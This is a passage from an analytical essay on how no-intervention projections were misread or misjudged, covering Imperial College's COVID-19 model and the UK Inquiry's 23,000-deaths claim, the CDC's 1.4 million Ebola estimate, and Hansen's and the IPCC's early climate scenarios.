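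| Japan | 1,055,426 | 469,064 | 8,967 | School closures, contact tracing, requests to stay at home |
| United States | 2,186,315 | 1,099,095 | 563,285 | Lockdowns of some form in 43 of 50 states |

Magness chose the first four countries because they avoided lockdowns or relied on them much less than Imperial advised. He concludes that the model greatly overestimates how many people would die without a lockdown.

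For Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, this equates having no lockdown with having no response, but these countries had other ways of stopping the virus. Ferguson and colleagues had cited South Korea as evidence that suppression was possible, and suggested that other countries could move to similar testing and tracing once their case numbers fell. Taiwan's ten deaths cannot be used to estimate how many people an unchecked epidemic would have killed there, because Taiwan had hardly any epidemic that year.

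Sweden is a much better example. It did respond, but its policy was close to Imperial's general-distancing scenario, which projected more than twice as many deaths as Sweden had after a year. For the first wave alone, Wood and colleagues compare about 35,000 projected deaths with fewer than 6,000 actual deaths. Sweden's toll after a year was also a little below the 14,518 deaths that Imperial projected for a severe lockdown in which people cut their contacts by 75% until a vaccine arrived. Using Imperial's spreadsheet to forecast Sweden's deaths without a lockdown would have given a badly wrong answer.

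When a member of the House of Lords asked Ferguson in June 2020 about the Uppsala projection for Sweden, he answered that the researchers "did not use our model". They had written their own code, but by their own account they based it on Ferguson's published framework. The dispute hardly matters because, as The Daily Economy points out, Imperial's own spreadsheet projected up to 90,157 deaths in an unmitigated Swedish epidemic, which is close to Uppsala's 96,000. The Uppsala team attributed the gap between its projections and actual deaths to voluntary changes in behaviour. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* raises a more basic problem, that a Swedish model of this kind has hundreds of parameters and no one could estimate them all from counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

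Magness weakens his case by describing the general-distancing scenario as a lockdown. He writes, for example, that Imperial projected 332,000 deaths in France under "lockdown-based" distancing, when France had 94,000. That scenario was a form of mitigation. Imperial's closest equivalent to a lockdown was the suppression scenario, for which it projected far fewer deaths.

He also argues that no country came close to its unmitigated projection within a year. Even in hard-hit Peru, Mexico and the Czech Republic, the general-distancing projections were 20% to 30% too high, according to The Daily Economy's *Imperial College Predicted Catastrophe in Every Country on Earth*. But Peru's count was badly incomplete. At the end of May 2021, Peru's government reviewed its records and raised the official toll from about 69,000 to about 180,000. If the March count was too low by a similar factor, Peru's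 deaths by then were already about twice the general-distancing projection. They would also be close to the unmitigated projection, since the unmitigated projections in Magness's table are about double the general-distancing ones.

Peru had an early and strict lockdown, so it is not an example of no intervention either, but it does show how deadly the virus could be. About 0.55% of Peru's 33 million people had died by then, compared with 0.78% of the population in Imperial's no-intervention scenario for Britain, and Peruvians are much younger on average than the British. Peru also ran short of oxygen and intensive-care beds, which made infections deadlier. Several hundred thousand deaths in Britain without intervention are therefore quite believable, though Peru's death toll can't confirm the exact figure.

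### Differences between people

Wood and colleagues also make a criticism that would apply even if nobody had responded to the epidemic. The models behind British policy allowed for differences in contact between age groups, but otherwise treated people as much the same. But some people meet far more people than others do, or catch infections more easily, and they tend to catch the virus first. Once they are immune, the people who remain are harder to infect, so the epidemic slows sooner than in those models.

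They express this with a number λ (lambda), which is 1 if everyone is equally likely to catch the virus and rises as people differ more. In a simple model, new infections are proportional to S, the share of people still susceptible. In their model, new infections are proportional to S^λ. Suppose a quarter of the population has caught the virus, so S is 0.75. With λ at 1, the virus spreads 25% more slowly than it would if everyone were still susceptible. With λ at 2.9, an estimate they cite for England and Scotland, it spreads 57% more slowly.

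The value of λ depends on how widely people vary. If their susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or skewed curve whose shape depends on a number k, then λ is 1 + 1/k. If they vary in how many contacts they have, it is 1 + 2/k. The effect of contacts is stronger because sociable people are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on. The final share infected, x, solves:

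x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1) × R₀ × x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

The age differences in the official models correspond to a λ of about 1.2. With an R₀ of 2.4, this gives 80% infected, almost exactly the share in Report 9, while a λ of 2.9 gives only 44%. If the fatality ratio stays the same, the 510,000 deaths fall to about 280,000. With the higher R₀ of 3.0 to 3.5, the toll is between 325,000 and 350,000. Wood and colleagues consider values of λ up to 5 realistic, and a λ of 5 with an R₀ of 2.4 would give about 175,000 deaths.

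Imperial's simulation did make some people far more infectious than others. This does not have the same effect as varying susceptibility, because a person who spreads the virus easily does not necessarily catch it easily. *Heterogeneity in susceptibility dictates the order of epidemiological models* (2020) also supports the criticism. In its analysis, differences in susceptibility can drastically change estimates of when an epidemic stops for lack of people to infect.

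λ is hard to estimate. Infections slow down when the most exposed people become immune, but they also slow down when everyone stays at home, and in 2020 both happened at once. People's habits also change, so someone with few contacts in April may have many in October. Tkachenko and colleagues, who estimated a λ above 4 for several American cities, concluded in 2021 that such differences bring "transient suppression" of an epidemic, "not herd immunity". Sweden's experience fits this conclusion, since more than half of its deaths in the first year came after the first wave, so whatever ended that wave had not protected the population from another.

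Even so, this is the best reason to think 510,000 was too high for an epidemic with no response. The figure left out a well-understood effect that could only have lowered it, perhaps by a third and perhaps by much more. It also left out deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals, which would have raised it by an unknown amount.

### Caution without orders

Many people would have avoided infection without a lockdown, which leaves the question of how much the lockdowns themselves added.

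Wood and colleagues argue that the pattern often cited in support of lockdowns, in which infections rise until a lockdown and then fall, is inevitable. Governments lock down as a last resort while cases and deaths are still rising, and both lag behind infections. To find out when infections peaked, they worked backwards from daily deaths. The time from infection to death varies, with a median of about 23 days, so they looked for a smooth curve of infections that would produce the observed deaths. In England the curve peaks before the lockdown of March 2020. A survey in which a random sample of people with antibodies were asked when their symptoms had begun gives a similar date. Across ten countries, only the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one coincided with the turning point in infections.

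This is good evidence that full lockdowns were often not needed to make infections fall, but not that infections would have fallen without any response. Before the British lockdown, the government had told people to avoid unnecessary contact and had closed schools and pubs.

A lockdown can also save lives after infections have peaked, by making them fall faster. *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) illustrates this with England's third lockdown. Daily deaths peaked at 1,328 on 19 January 2021 and then fell by about 28% a week, with 33,773 deaths over the next 100 days. Had they fallen by only 10% a week, there would have been 65,100. Johnson makes clear that the 10% is just an example, but it shows that two policies can both shrink an epidemic and still differ by some 30,000 deaths. Nearly all of the 33,773 deaths came in the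 first 60 days, so he also thinks the case for keeping restrictions beyond two months was weaker.

Voluntary caution can help in much the same way, by delaying infections until a vaccine arrives. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) describes a model in which a fairly small change in behaviour delayed the peak of an epidemic by up to 50%.

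Britain came closest to testing a projection without new restrictions in December 2021, when the omicron variant arrived. Modellers in London and Warwick, not the Imperial team, projected how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would need if the government did not lock down again. The government did not, and patients needed far fewer beds than in the scenarios its advisers relied on. Warwick had included a scenario in which omicron was only a tenth as severe as the previous variant, and the outcome fell within the low end of its range, but the advisers had not presented that scenario as credible. People may have been more careful that winter, and many had received booster vaccinations. Still, government policy matched what the projections assumed, so it is hard to defend them by arguing that this assumption failed.

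Wood and colleagues also object that the advisers attached probabilities to what they insisted were projections, not predictions. A minister can't do much with the probability of an outcome in a model without some idea of how closely the model resembles the country. This is also a fair complaint about Report 9.

### The 23,000 deaths

People who favour lockdowns have made the opposite mistake, treating a modelled counterfactual as an established fact. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on the government's pandemic decisions concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that this would have reduced deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000, up to 1 July 2020. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* used the equally confident phrase "Modelling shows". The percentage came from Ferguson's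 evidence and an Imperial study by Knock and colleagues.

Ed Humpherson, who heads the regulator of official statistics, wrote to the Inquiry in *Letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation dated 19 February 2026*. His first objection was that "established" and "would have been reduced" made the result sound far more certain than any such modelling can be. He did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusion about the timing of the lockdown.

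His second point was that the Inquiry had described the wrong scenario. The Office for Statistics Regulation had checked with Ferguson, who confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures, which the government announced on 16 March, a week earlier. In the model, people start keeping apart around 9 March and the lockdown follows a week later. In the Inquiry's version, Britain locks down on about 16 March with no voluntary measures beforehand. That would probably have saved fewer lives, because the virus would have had another week to spread freely.

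The reasoning behind the estimate is sound. Rice and colleagues suggest that cases may have been doubling every three days in early March, which would multiply them by five in a week, so stopping the epidemic a week sooner could have prevented a great many deaths. How many depends on how far the spread had already slowed by the time of the lockdown, which Wood and colleagues dispute. The Imperial study allowed the rate of contact between people to change direction only at 12 chosen dates, most of them tied to government action, and it showed infections surging until the eve of the lockdown. When Wood and Wit reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve and some corrected inputs, infections peaked earlier. If they are right, voluntary measures had already slowed the spread substantially, and bringing forward the lockdown alone would have achieved less.

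Other critics doubt that the timing of lockdowns mattered much. UnHerd (2025) quoted a study in the journal Health Economics that did not find lower excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. Such comparisons have a weakness, since governments facing the worst outbreaks also have the most reason to act quickly.

The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" was "too definitive". He said the full report used more careful language and promised stricter checks on the statistics in future summaries. He conceded less about the scenario, writing that the Imperial paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures were moved as well, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position".

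## The 2014 estimate of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a no-intervention projection for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected that without "additional interventions or changes in community behavior", Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million counting unreported ones. The whole epidemic, which also struck Guinea, ended with about 28,600 recorded cases.

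### From a spreadsheet to 1.4 million

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. The CDC team modelled the spread in an Excel spreadsheet called EbolaResponse. In the model, infected people incubate the virus for about six days on average and are then infectious for another six, which includes the time up to a traditional burial. A patient in a treatment unit infects 0.12 other people on average. A patient who stays at home or in a community setting with precautions, including a safe burial if needed, infects 0.18. A patient at home with no effective isolation infects 1.8.

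Before the response grew, the model had about 10% of Liberian patients in treatment units and 8% in safer care at home or in the community. The average number of people each patient infected was therefore:

0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

Each round of infections was about one and a half times the size of the last. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone.

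To get these values, the team adjusted the infection risks, the shares of patients in each setting and the number of imported cases until the model's totals matched the reported ones, judging the match by eye. The model gave 1,552 cases in Liberia by 28 August, against 1,550 reported. This close match is weak evidence for the model because the team could adjust so many values to produce it. The model's totals for about two weeks later are better evidence, as they were within 10% of the reported totals in both countries.

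The team then corrected for unreported cases. The model estimated that Ebola patients in Liberia were using 143 hospital beds on 28 August, but experts put the number at about 320, which is 2.2 times as high. The team used a correction factor of 2.5 and applied it to Sierra Leone as well. They acknowledged that the factor could change substantially over time, and that the experts' figure might not account for patients turned away from full treatment units. A factor of 2 would have turned 550,000 reported cases into a total of 1.1 million instead of 1.4 million.

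Most of the 1.4 million comes from extrapolation. The model gave 8,000 reported cases by 30 September, and 20 January was 112 days after that. If cases double every 20 days, the total is:

8,000 × 2^(112/20) ≈ 390,000

The model's total is higher because cases grew faster in Liberia, which came to account for most of the total. Nothing in the model slows the epidemic appreciably until 40% to 50% of the population has caught the virus, so the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If cases double every 25 days instead of every 20, the same calculation gives about 180,000. Imperial's figure for an unchecked COVID-19 epidemic was much less sensitive to the growth rate because it covered the whole epidemic.

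Meltzer and colleagues warned that people might change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, and that it might be better to limit projections to about three months. Their projection for January extended almost five months past their last data. The CDC's announcement, as published by Infection Control Today, gave "a range of between 550,000 and 1.4 million cases". Both numbers describe the same projected epidemic, first without and then with unreported cases, rather than a range of possible epidemics. Neither allows for any error in the growth rate.

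### The scenario in which the epidemic ends

In a much more hopeful scenario in the same paper, about 70% of patients are in treatment units or in safer care elsewhere by late December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. With 25% in treatment units and 45% in safer care at home or in the community, each patient infects about 0.65 others, so the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had grown. By the same arithmetic, isolating half the patients would have been roughly enough to stop the growth.

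Meltzer and colleagues also estimated the effect of delay. If Liberia started moving patients into treatment units on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178. With a two-month delay, there would be 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January, and the number would still be rising.

The 1.4 million figure made the headlines, as The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* recalled early in 2015. One likely reason is that the paper's text gives the total number of cases for the scenario with no further intervention, but not for the scenario in which the epidemic ends. Readers had to find that total on a graph in the appendix. The paper was otherwise carefully written. Its summary omits the 1.4 million figure and ends by describing the higher projections as "very unlikely" once the planned measures were in place.

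In *Ebola in West Africa* (2015), Frieden and Damon of the CDC reported that the model had projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January with urgent action, which "closely matched" the 8,500 to 24,000 that occurred. The 24,000 figure must include an allowance for unreported cases, so comparing 10,000 with 8,500 is more reliable. That is a good result, but the model's other intervention scenario was far too high. It projected that new cases in Liberia would peak at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September. Reported cases peaked at 420 a week, according to *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia* (Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues, 2017). The scenario held the share of patients in safer care outside treatment units at 8%, so it left out most of what ordinary Liberians might do for themselves.

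### The exchange in Nature

By early November 2014 the epidemic in Liberia was shrinking. Declan Butler wrote in Nature that "on-the-ground data contradict the projections of published models", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work* (2014). Caitlin Rivers (2014), in *Ebola*, a letter to Nature written with many other researchers, replied that Butler had misrepresented what the models were for. The models had helped to inspire the international response and to compare policies. The fall in case counts below the modelled baseline was an early sign that the response was working.

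Rivers was right that a baseline is useful for judging policies, and that Butler should not have scored it as a forecast. But case counts would also fall below a baseline that was too high, so the gap alone can't show that the response worked. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, a paper by Rivers's own team from earlier that year, had also modelled the effect of responding. It forecast an epidemic with no sign of a peak by 31 December, and in its model better contact tracing and infection control reduced cases but could not halt the epidemic, even in combination. Cases had peaked in both Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of November.

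News coverage was often less careful than Butler's. In January 2015 the public radio station KAZU (2015) called the 1.4 million "wildly inflated" without mentioning the no-intervention condition, and compared it with the roughly 21,000 cases counted by then. The 1.4 million included unreported cases, which the count left out. The comparable projection was 550,000, still about 26 times the count. KAZU also recalled forecasts that were too low, including World Health Organization officials' initial expectation that they would contain the outbreak at a few hundred cases.

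Meltzer defended the projections in Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted* by saying that they assumed no further interventions or changes in behaviour. "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong," he added. He concedes too much by saying "wrong", because there were further interventions and people did change their behaviour.

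### How the models performed

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published modelling studies. Of the 22 forecasts of total cases that assumed no response beyond what was already in place, 18 were too high. Overestimates are expected if the response worked, so they don't show that the models were bad. More tellingly, the average percentage error grew by 29% with each week added to the forecast horizon. It was 90% lower in models that restrained growth, for example by letting transmission decline over time or by allowing for uneven contact between places.

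Some of those restraints represent people's reactions, which the CDC had deliberately excluded. But uneven contact can slow an epidemic even if nobody reacts. A family that catches Ebola at a funeral may soon run out of relatives and neighbours to infect, whereas a model that mixes the whole country together assumes they can infect anyone still susceptible. To this extent, the CDC's method would have overestimated cases even if its condition had held.

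A model with a lower projection could also be wrong. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted an S-shaped curve to Liberian cases up to late October and correctly concluded that exponential growth was over. It projected that 0.1% to 0.12% of the population, about 4,300 to 5,200 people, would be infected in total, but Liberia already had 6,525 reported cases by the end of October.

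Aaron King, an ecologist at the University of Michigan, said in the university's *Faulty modeling studies led to overstated predictions of Ebola outbreak* (2015) that the predictions were wrong "not only because of the successful intervention" but also because the forecasting methods were inappropriate. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015), King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues argue that some common practices produce large errors and also hide them by making estimates look too certain. One is fitting a model to cumulative cases. Each day's total contains all the earlier ones, so the totals look much smoother than the underlying data. Chretien and colleagues found that estimates of Ebola's basic reproduction number had uncertainty ranges about 85% narrower when modellers used cumulative counts. The CDC team also fitted its model to cumulative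 counts, and gave no uncertainty range for the growth rate.

### Treatment beds, burials and behaviour

The best test of the defence is Liberia up to 31 October 2014. By then the CDC's August trend would have produced about 23,000 reported cases, three and a half times the actual number. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) used EbolaResponse to estimate how many cases the response had prevented since 23 September. They refitted the model to the actual epidemic, then moved patients in the model out of treatment units, safer community care, or both, and counted the extra cases.

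| Liberia, total by 31 October 2014 | Reported cases |
|---|---|
| Projection from the August trend | about 23,000 |
| Refitted model, no treatment units or safer community care after 23 September | about 15,300 |
| Refitted model, no safer community care | about 10,700 |
| Refitted model, no treatment units | about 8,500 |
| Refitted model, with both | 6,218 |
| Actual count | 6,525 |

In this analysis, treatment units prevented about 2,200 cases, and safer community care, including safe burials, prevented about 4,500. Together they prevented about 9,100, more than the sum, because preventing a case also prevents the later cases it would have caused.

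By the CDC's own estimate, this accounts for only a little over half of the gap. With all isolation and safe burial after 23 September removed from the model, the total is still about 7,700 below the original projection, even though the original assumed that 18% of patients were in safer settings. So either transmission had already slowed by late September, or the August trend was a poor guide, or both. The split between beds and behaviour is also uncertain, because Washington and Meltzer didn't measure how many patients were in each setting but chose the shares that made the model fit. If people stopped touching the sick out of fear, the effect would appear in the model as community care.

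Kirsch and colleagues compared the timing of each measure with the course of the epidemic. They estimate that the reproduction number in Liberia began to fall in mid-August and dropped below one around 24 September. The first US-funded treatment unit opened in the second week of November. By 1 December Liberia had nearly 800 treatment beds, and fewer than 20% of them were occupied. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to changes in behaviour within local communities, along with safe burials and better leadership. In a survey in July, 84% of Liberians did not believe that Ebola was in the country. By the end of September, 98% of people surveyed in five counties believed it was real.

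Two of these authors worked for Liberia's health ministry, which had reason to stress the local effort, just as the CDC had reason to stress its own. But the order of events is hard to dispute. Most of the beds opened too late to reverse the Liberian epidemic, though the few hundred that opened in August and September probably helped.

Beds seem to have mattered more in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in November as new facilities were opening. In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues estimate that additional beds prevented about 56,600 cases there by early February 2015. Their model lets community transmission change over time and keeps those changes when it removes the beds, so the estimate doesn't include cases prevented by caution or safe burials. It depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of cases were reported. If 40%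 were reported, the estimate falls to 29,200, and if 80% were, it rises to 148,000.

Kucharski and colleagues noted that holding transmission at its early level, as the CDC had done, would make the estimated number of cases prevented "extremely large". They doubted that transmission would have stayed unchanged for so long, because people in earlier Ebola epidemics had changed their behaviour without outside help.

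The estimate of 1.4 million cases was therefore misread, and it remains untested under the exact condition it assumed. It was probably also too high, though no one can say by how much, because most of the slowdown came from changes that the condition ruled out. The condition itself was hardly credible over five months, because it required people to go on nursing the sick and washing the dead as before while more than one in eight of them caught Ebola. Crediting the whole shortfall to foreign aid, as a simple appeal to the preparedness paradox would, is as mistaken as calling the figure a failed forecast.

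### What the estimate was for

The CDC wanted the estimate to show what would happen without more help, how much help would end the epidemic, and how much harm waiting would do. Its staff believe it worked. Frieden and Damon call the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, 2016), the agency's retrospective, reports that officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the estimates. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion, nearly half of it from the United States.

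This testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer, since Thomas Frieden was the CDC's director and Inger Damon had co-written the original estimate. President Obama announced the main American plan, with 3,000 troops and 1,700 beds, on 16 September, a week before the CDC published its figures, so publication can't have prompted that announcement. Officials may well have seen the results earlier, because the CDC had been modelling the epidemic since August.

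The retrospective also acknowledges that people unfamiliar with modelling struggled to interpret the estimates and their assumptions. It then describes the initial estimates as "a worst-case scenario", which is unhelpful because the 550,000 figure assumed only that the trend at the time would continue. Faster spread in the crowded capitals, for example, could have produced more cases.

The estimate's critics provide better evidence of its influence. According to Kirsch and colleagues, the CDC's figures and similar models reinforced plans for a massive expansion of treatment beds. As a result, builders in Liberia were still putting up treatment units while cases were disappearing. If the alarm saved lives through extra beds, it probably did so mainly in Sierra Leone. Kucharski and colleagues estimate that opening the beds there four weeks earlier would have prevented another 12,500 cases.

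## The climate scenarios of 1988 and 1990

The disputes over COVID-19 and Ebola are hard to settle partly because nobody knows exactly how much people changed their behaviour. Climate projections are easier to check because people warm the planet mainly by adding greenhouse gases to the air, and instruments record the amount of each gas. Scientists can therefore compare a scenario's assumptions with what happened, and estimate what the model would have projected with the correct ones. They have done this for two well-known early projections of global warming, one presented to the US Senate by the NASA scientist James Hansen in 1988 and the other published by the IPCC in 1990.

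### Hansen's three scenarios

On 23 June 1988 Hansen told a Senate committee that the world was warming and that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause. He also presented results from a climate model that his team at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies had run for three possible futures. In Scenario A, greenhouse gas emissions keep growing by about 1.5% a year, so each year's increase is bigger than the last. In Scenario B, emissions grow more slowly. In Scenario C, countries cut emissions so sharply that greenhouse gas levels stop rising after 2000. Scenarios B and C also include a large volcanic eruption in 1995, which cools the planet for a while.

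In their paper that year, Hansen's team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". They wrote that Scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality", because its exponential growth would run into limited resources. Scenario A comes closest to a no-intervention projection, and Scenario C shows the effect of a strong response.

The team also gave readers some reason to take Scenario A for a forecast. They titled the paper *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model*. *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* (2008), a post on the sceptical blog Climate Audit, points out that one of the paper's main graphs showed only Scenario A out to 2050. At the hearing, Hansen called Scenario A "business as usual", but his maps of future temperatures were for Scenario B (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, 1988). A senator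 could reasonably have taken either scenario for the one Hansen expected.

### The graph without Scenarios B and C

Ten years later Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, argued before a House committee against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under which rich countries would cut their emissions. In his testimony, published by the Cato Institute (1998), he said that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997, but that surface records showed only 0.11°C. He called the forecast "an astounding failure". The 0.45°C came from Scenario A. Michaels had removed the other two scenarios from the graph and did not mention them in his testimony.

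The two men debated in New York that November, and the transcript was published as Hansen and Michaels (2000), *A public debate on the science of global warming*. Hansen said that greenhouse gases had followed Scenarios B and C "almost exactly", and that ten years of temperatures were not enough for a conclusive test. Michaels used Scenario A again, but this time he stated its condition, calling it the forecast "if we did nothing". He added that the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), powerful greenhouse gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, was too recent and too small to change the result.

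Hansen was right about the short record. A critical blog post, *Pat Michaels* (2010), points out that 1988 was 0.07°C warmer than 1987. Starting the comparison in 1987 gives an observed rise of 0.18°C and a Scenario A rise of 0.44°C, so the projected warming is about 2.4 times the observed warming instead of four times. A comparison that changes this much when its start moves by one year can't show much about the model.

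The claim spread anyway. In his 2004 novel *State of Fear*, Michael Crichton put Hansen's error at 300%. The columnist Robert Novak put it at 400% in 2006, according to *The heat is rising at the Washington Post* (2006), a post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. In World Watch (2006), Hansen traced a figure of 450% to Michaels and called it "a dirty trick" to show only one scenario. In another reply, published by the American Physical Society, Hansen asked whether this came close to scientific fraud.

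In a reply quoted by Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate sceptics, Michaels said he had chosen the scenario that Hansen himself called "business-as-usual". He was right about Hansen's wording. He also claimed that he had wanted to show how quickly the common assumption of exponential growth in greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide, could fail. But he had told Congress that the model's forecast had failed, and carbon dioxide was a poor example. *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (Climate Audit, 2008) showed that its concentration in both scenarios barely differed from the measured one up to 2006. The scenarios' errors were mostly in other gases.

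In his testimony, Michaels had suggested that greenhouse gases might be growing more slowly than projected. Scenarios B and C would have shown Congress how much slower growth could reduce the projected warming. Twenty years later, he and Ryan Maue did discuss all three scenarios in the Wall Street Journal, as Paraskova (2018) reported.

Hansen overstated Scenario B's accuracy in his reply to Crichton, calling it "almost dead on the money", though he admitted that the close match was partly luck. His model warmed by 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled, and by then he thought the true figure was nearer 3°C. More years of data showed that Scenario B was clearly too warm. *How Well Has Hansen's 1988 Climate Model Performed?* (2025) still finds that observed temperatures are closer to Scenario B than to A or C, with warming a little slower than projected.

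### The IPCC's "Business-as-Usual"

The IPCC officially adopted the label "Business-as-Usual" in 1990, in the *Policymakers Summary* of its first report. Under that scenario, it projected that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade over the next century and that sea level would rise by about 6 cm per decade, reaching 65 cm by the end of the century. It also published three scenarios with progressively stricter emissions controls, in which the world warmed more slowly.

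Even this early business-as-usual scenario included some policy. It assumed that countries would carry out the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer by cutting CFCs, though with only partial participation. It also assumed heavy coal use and few other limits on greenhouse gases.

The label "business as usual" suits a no-policy scenario only while there is no climate policy. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, writes in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that it at first made sense to study a range of futures without climate policy, but countries have since acted and "'business' is no longer 'usual'". The label later caused a much bigger dispute over RCP8.5.

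The world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since the 1980s, so someone who reads the IPCC's projection of 0.3°C per decade as a forecast will conclude that it was much too high. That difference alone does not show whether the climate model was at fault.

### Separating the emissions from the physics

Radiative forcing is the change in the balance between the energy Earth absorbs from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. Climate scientists measure it in watts per square metre. In a 1998 debate, Hansen compared the forcing from greenhouse gases since the Industrial Revolution to two miniature Christmas tree bulbs burning day and night over every square metre of the planet.

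The economist Ross McKitrick (2020), a critic of mainstream climate science, explains that a warming projection has two parts. The first is how fast forcing grows, which depends heavily on assumptions about people and their economies. The second is how much the planet warms for a given amount of forcing, which is a matter of physics. A model can get the second part right and still project the wrong temperature if its emissions inputs are wrong.

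In *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, Schmidt (2018) compared forcing and warming for each of Hansen's scenarios. The warming rates below cover 1984 to 2017, and the forcing comparison covers 1984 to 2012.

| | Projected or observed warming per decade | Growth in forcing compared with the actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33°C | almost twice as large |
| Scenario B | 0.28°C | 20–30% larger |
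| Scenario C | 0.16°C | about 40% smaller |
| Observed | 0.19–0.21°C | – |

Schmidt then cut Scenario B's warming rate of 0.28°C per decade by 20–30% to allow for the excess forcing, which gives 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade. Strictly, removing an excess of 20–30% means dividing by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C, still much closer to the observed rate than the original 0.28°C.

Michaels himself told Congress in 1998 that the latest findings pointed to about 1.0°C of warming over the next century, an average of 0.1°C per decade. The observed rate in the table is about twice that.

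Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, used a more formal method. They divided warming by the growth in forcing and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming and ΔF the growth in human-caused forcing over the same period, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The result is roughly how much the world would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubled, if warming stayed in proportion to forcing. It is lower than the eventual warming because the oceans heat up slowly.

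Suppose, in round numbers, that actual forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade and the world warmed by 0.18°C per decade. The implied response is:

3.7 × 0.18 / 0.4 ≈ 1.67°C

Hausfather and colleagues found that from 1988 to 2017 Scenario B warmed 54% more than the real world, while its forcing grew 27% faster. Its implied response is therefore:

1.67 × 1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 2.02°C

The round numbers affect the two values in degrees but not the ratio between them. Scenario B warmed about 21% more per unit of forcing than the real world did. With the actual forcing, its warming would have been about 21% too high instead of 54%.

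Hausfather and colleagues count Scenario B as consistent with observations after this adjustment, because the 21% gap is within the combined uncertainty of the temperature and forcing estimates. Part of the gap arises because the model gives air temperatures everywhere, whereas the observations use water temperatures at sea, which lowers the observed trend by about 7%. But Hansen's own admission about the model's 4.2°C sensitivity suggests that the model was also too sensitive. People misread Scenario B when they treated its emissions as a prediction, but its physics was probably somewhat wrong as well.

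### Seventeen past projections

Hausfather and colleagues applied the same test to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including Hansen's three and the IPCC's from 1990. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

Without adjustment, 10 of the 17 projections matched the observed warming. Four were too warm: Hansen's Scenarios A and B, a 1977 projection by the economist William Nordhaus, and a 1981 projection by Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson. Three were too cool: Hansen's Scenario C, one of two scenarios he and his colleagues published in 1981, and a 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Schneider.

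After the adjustment for forcing, 14 projections matched observations. Five of the seven misses became matches, but a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell became a miss. It combined the right warming with too little forcing, so its implied response was too high. Rasool and Schneider's projection was still too cool, and Scenario C still missed, now because its implied response was too high.

Scenario C's result shows a limit of the method. The scenario came from the same model as Scenarios A and B, with the same physics, but its forcing hardly grew after 2000, while the simulated planet was still warming in response to earlier increases. Dividing this continued warming by a small growth in forcing gives a misleadingly high response. The adjustment works best when the assumed forcing grows at close to the real rate.

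Hausfather and colleagues' skill scores suggest that the adjustment is not just a way to excuse bad projections. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a projection did no better than assuming no change. The adjustment raises Scenario B's score from 0.48 to 0.79 and Scenario A's from 0.38 to 0.81, but it lowers others, so the average across all 17 projections stays at 0.69. Several models from the 1970s had matched the observed warming because two errors cancelled out. They left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and they left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too large.

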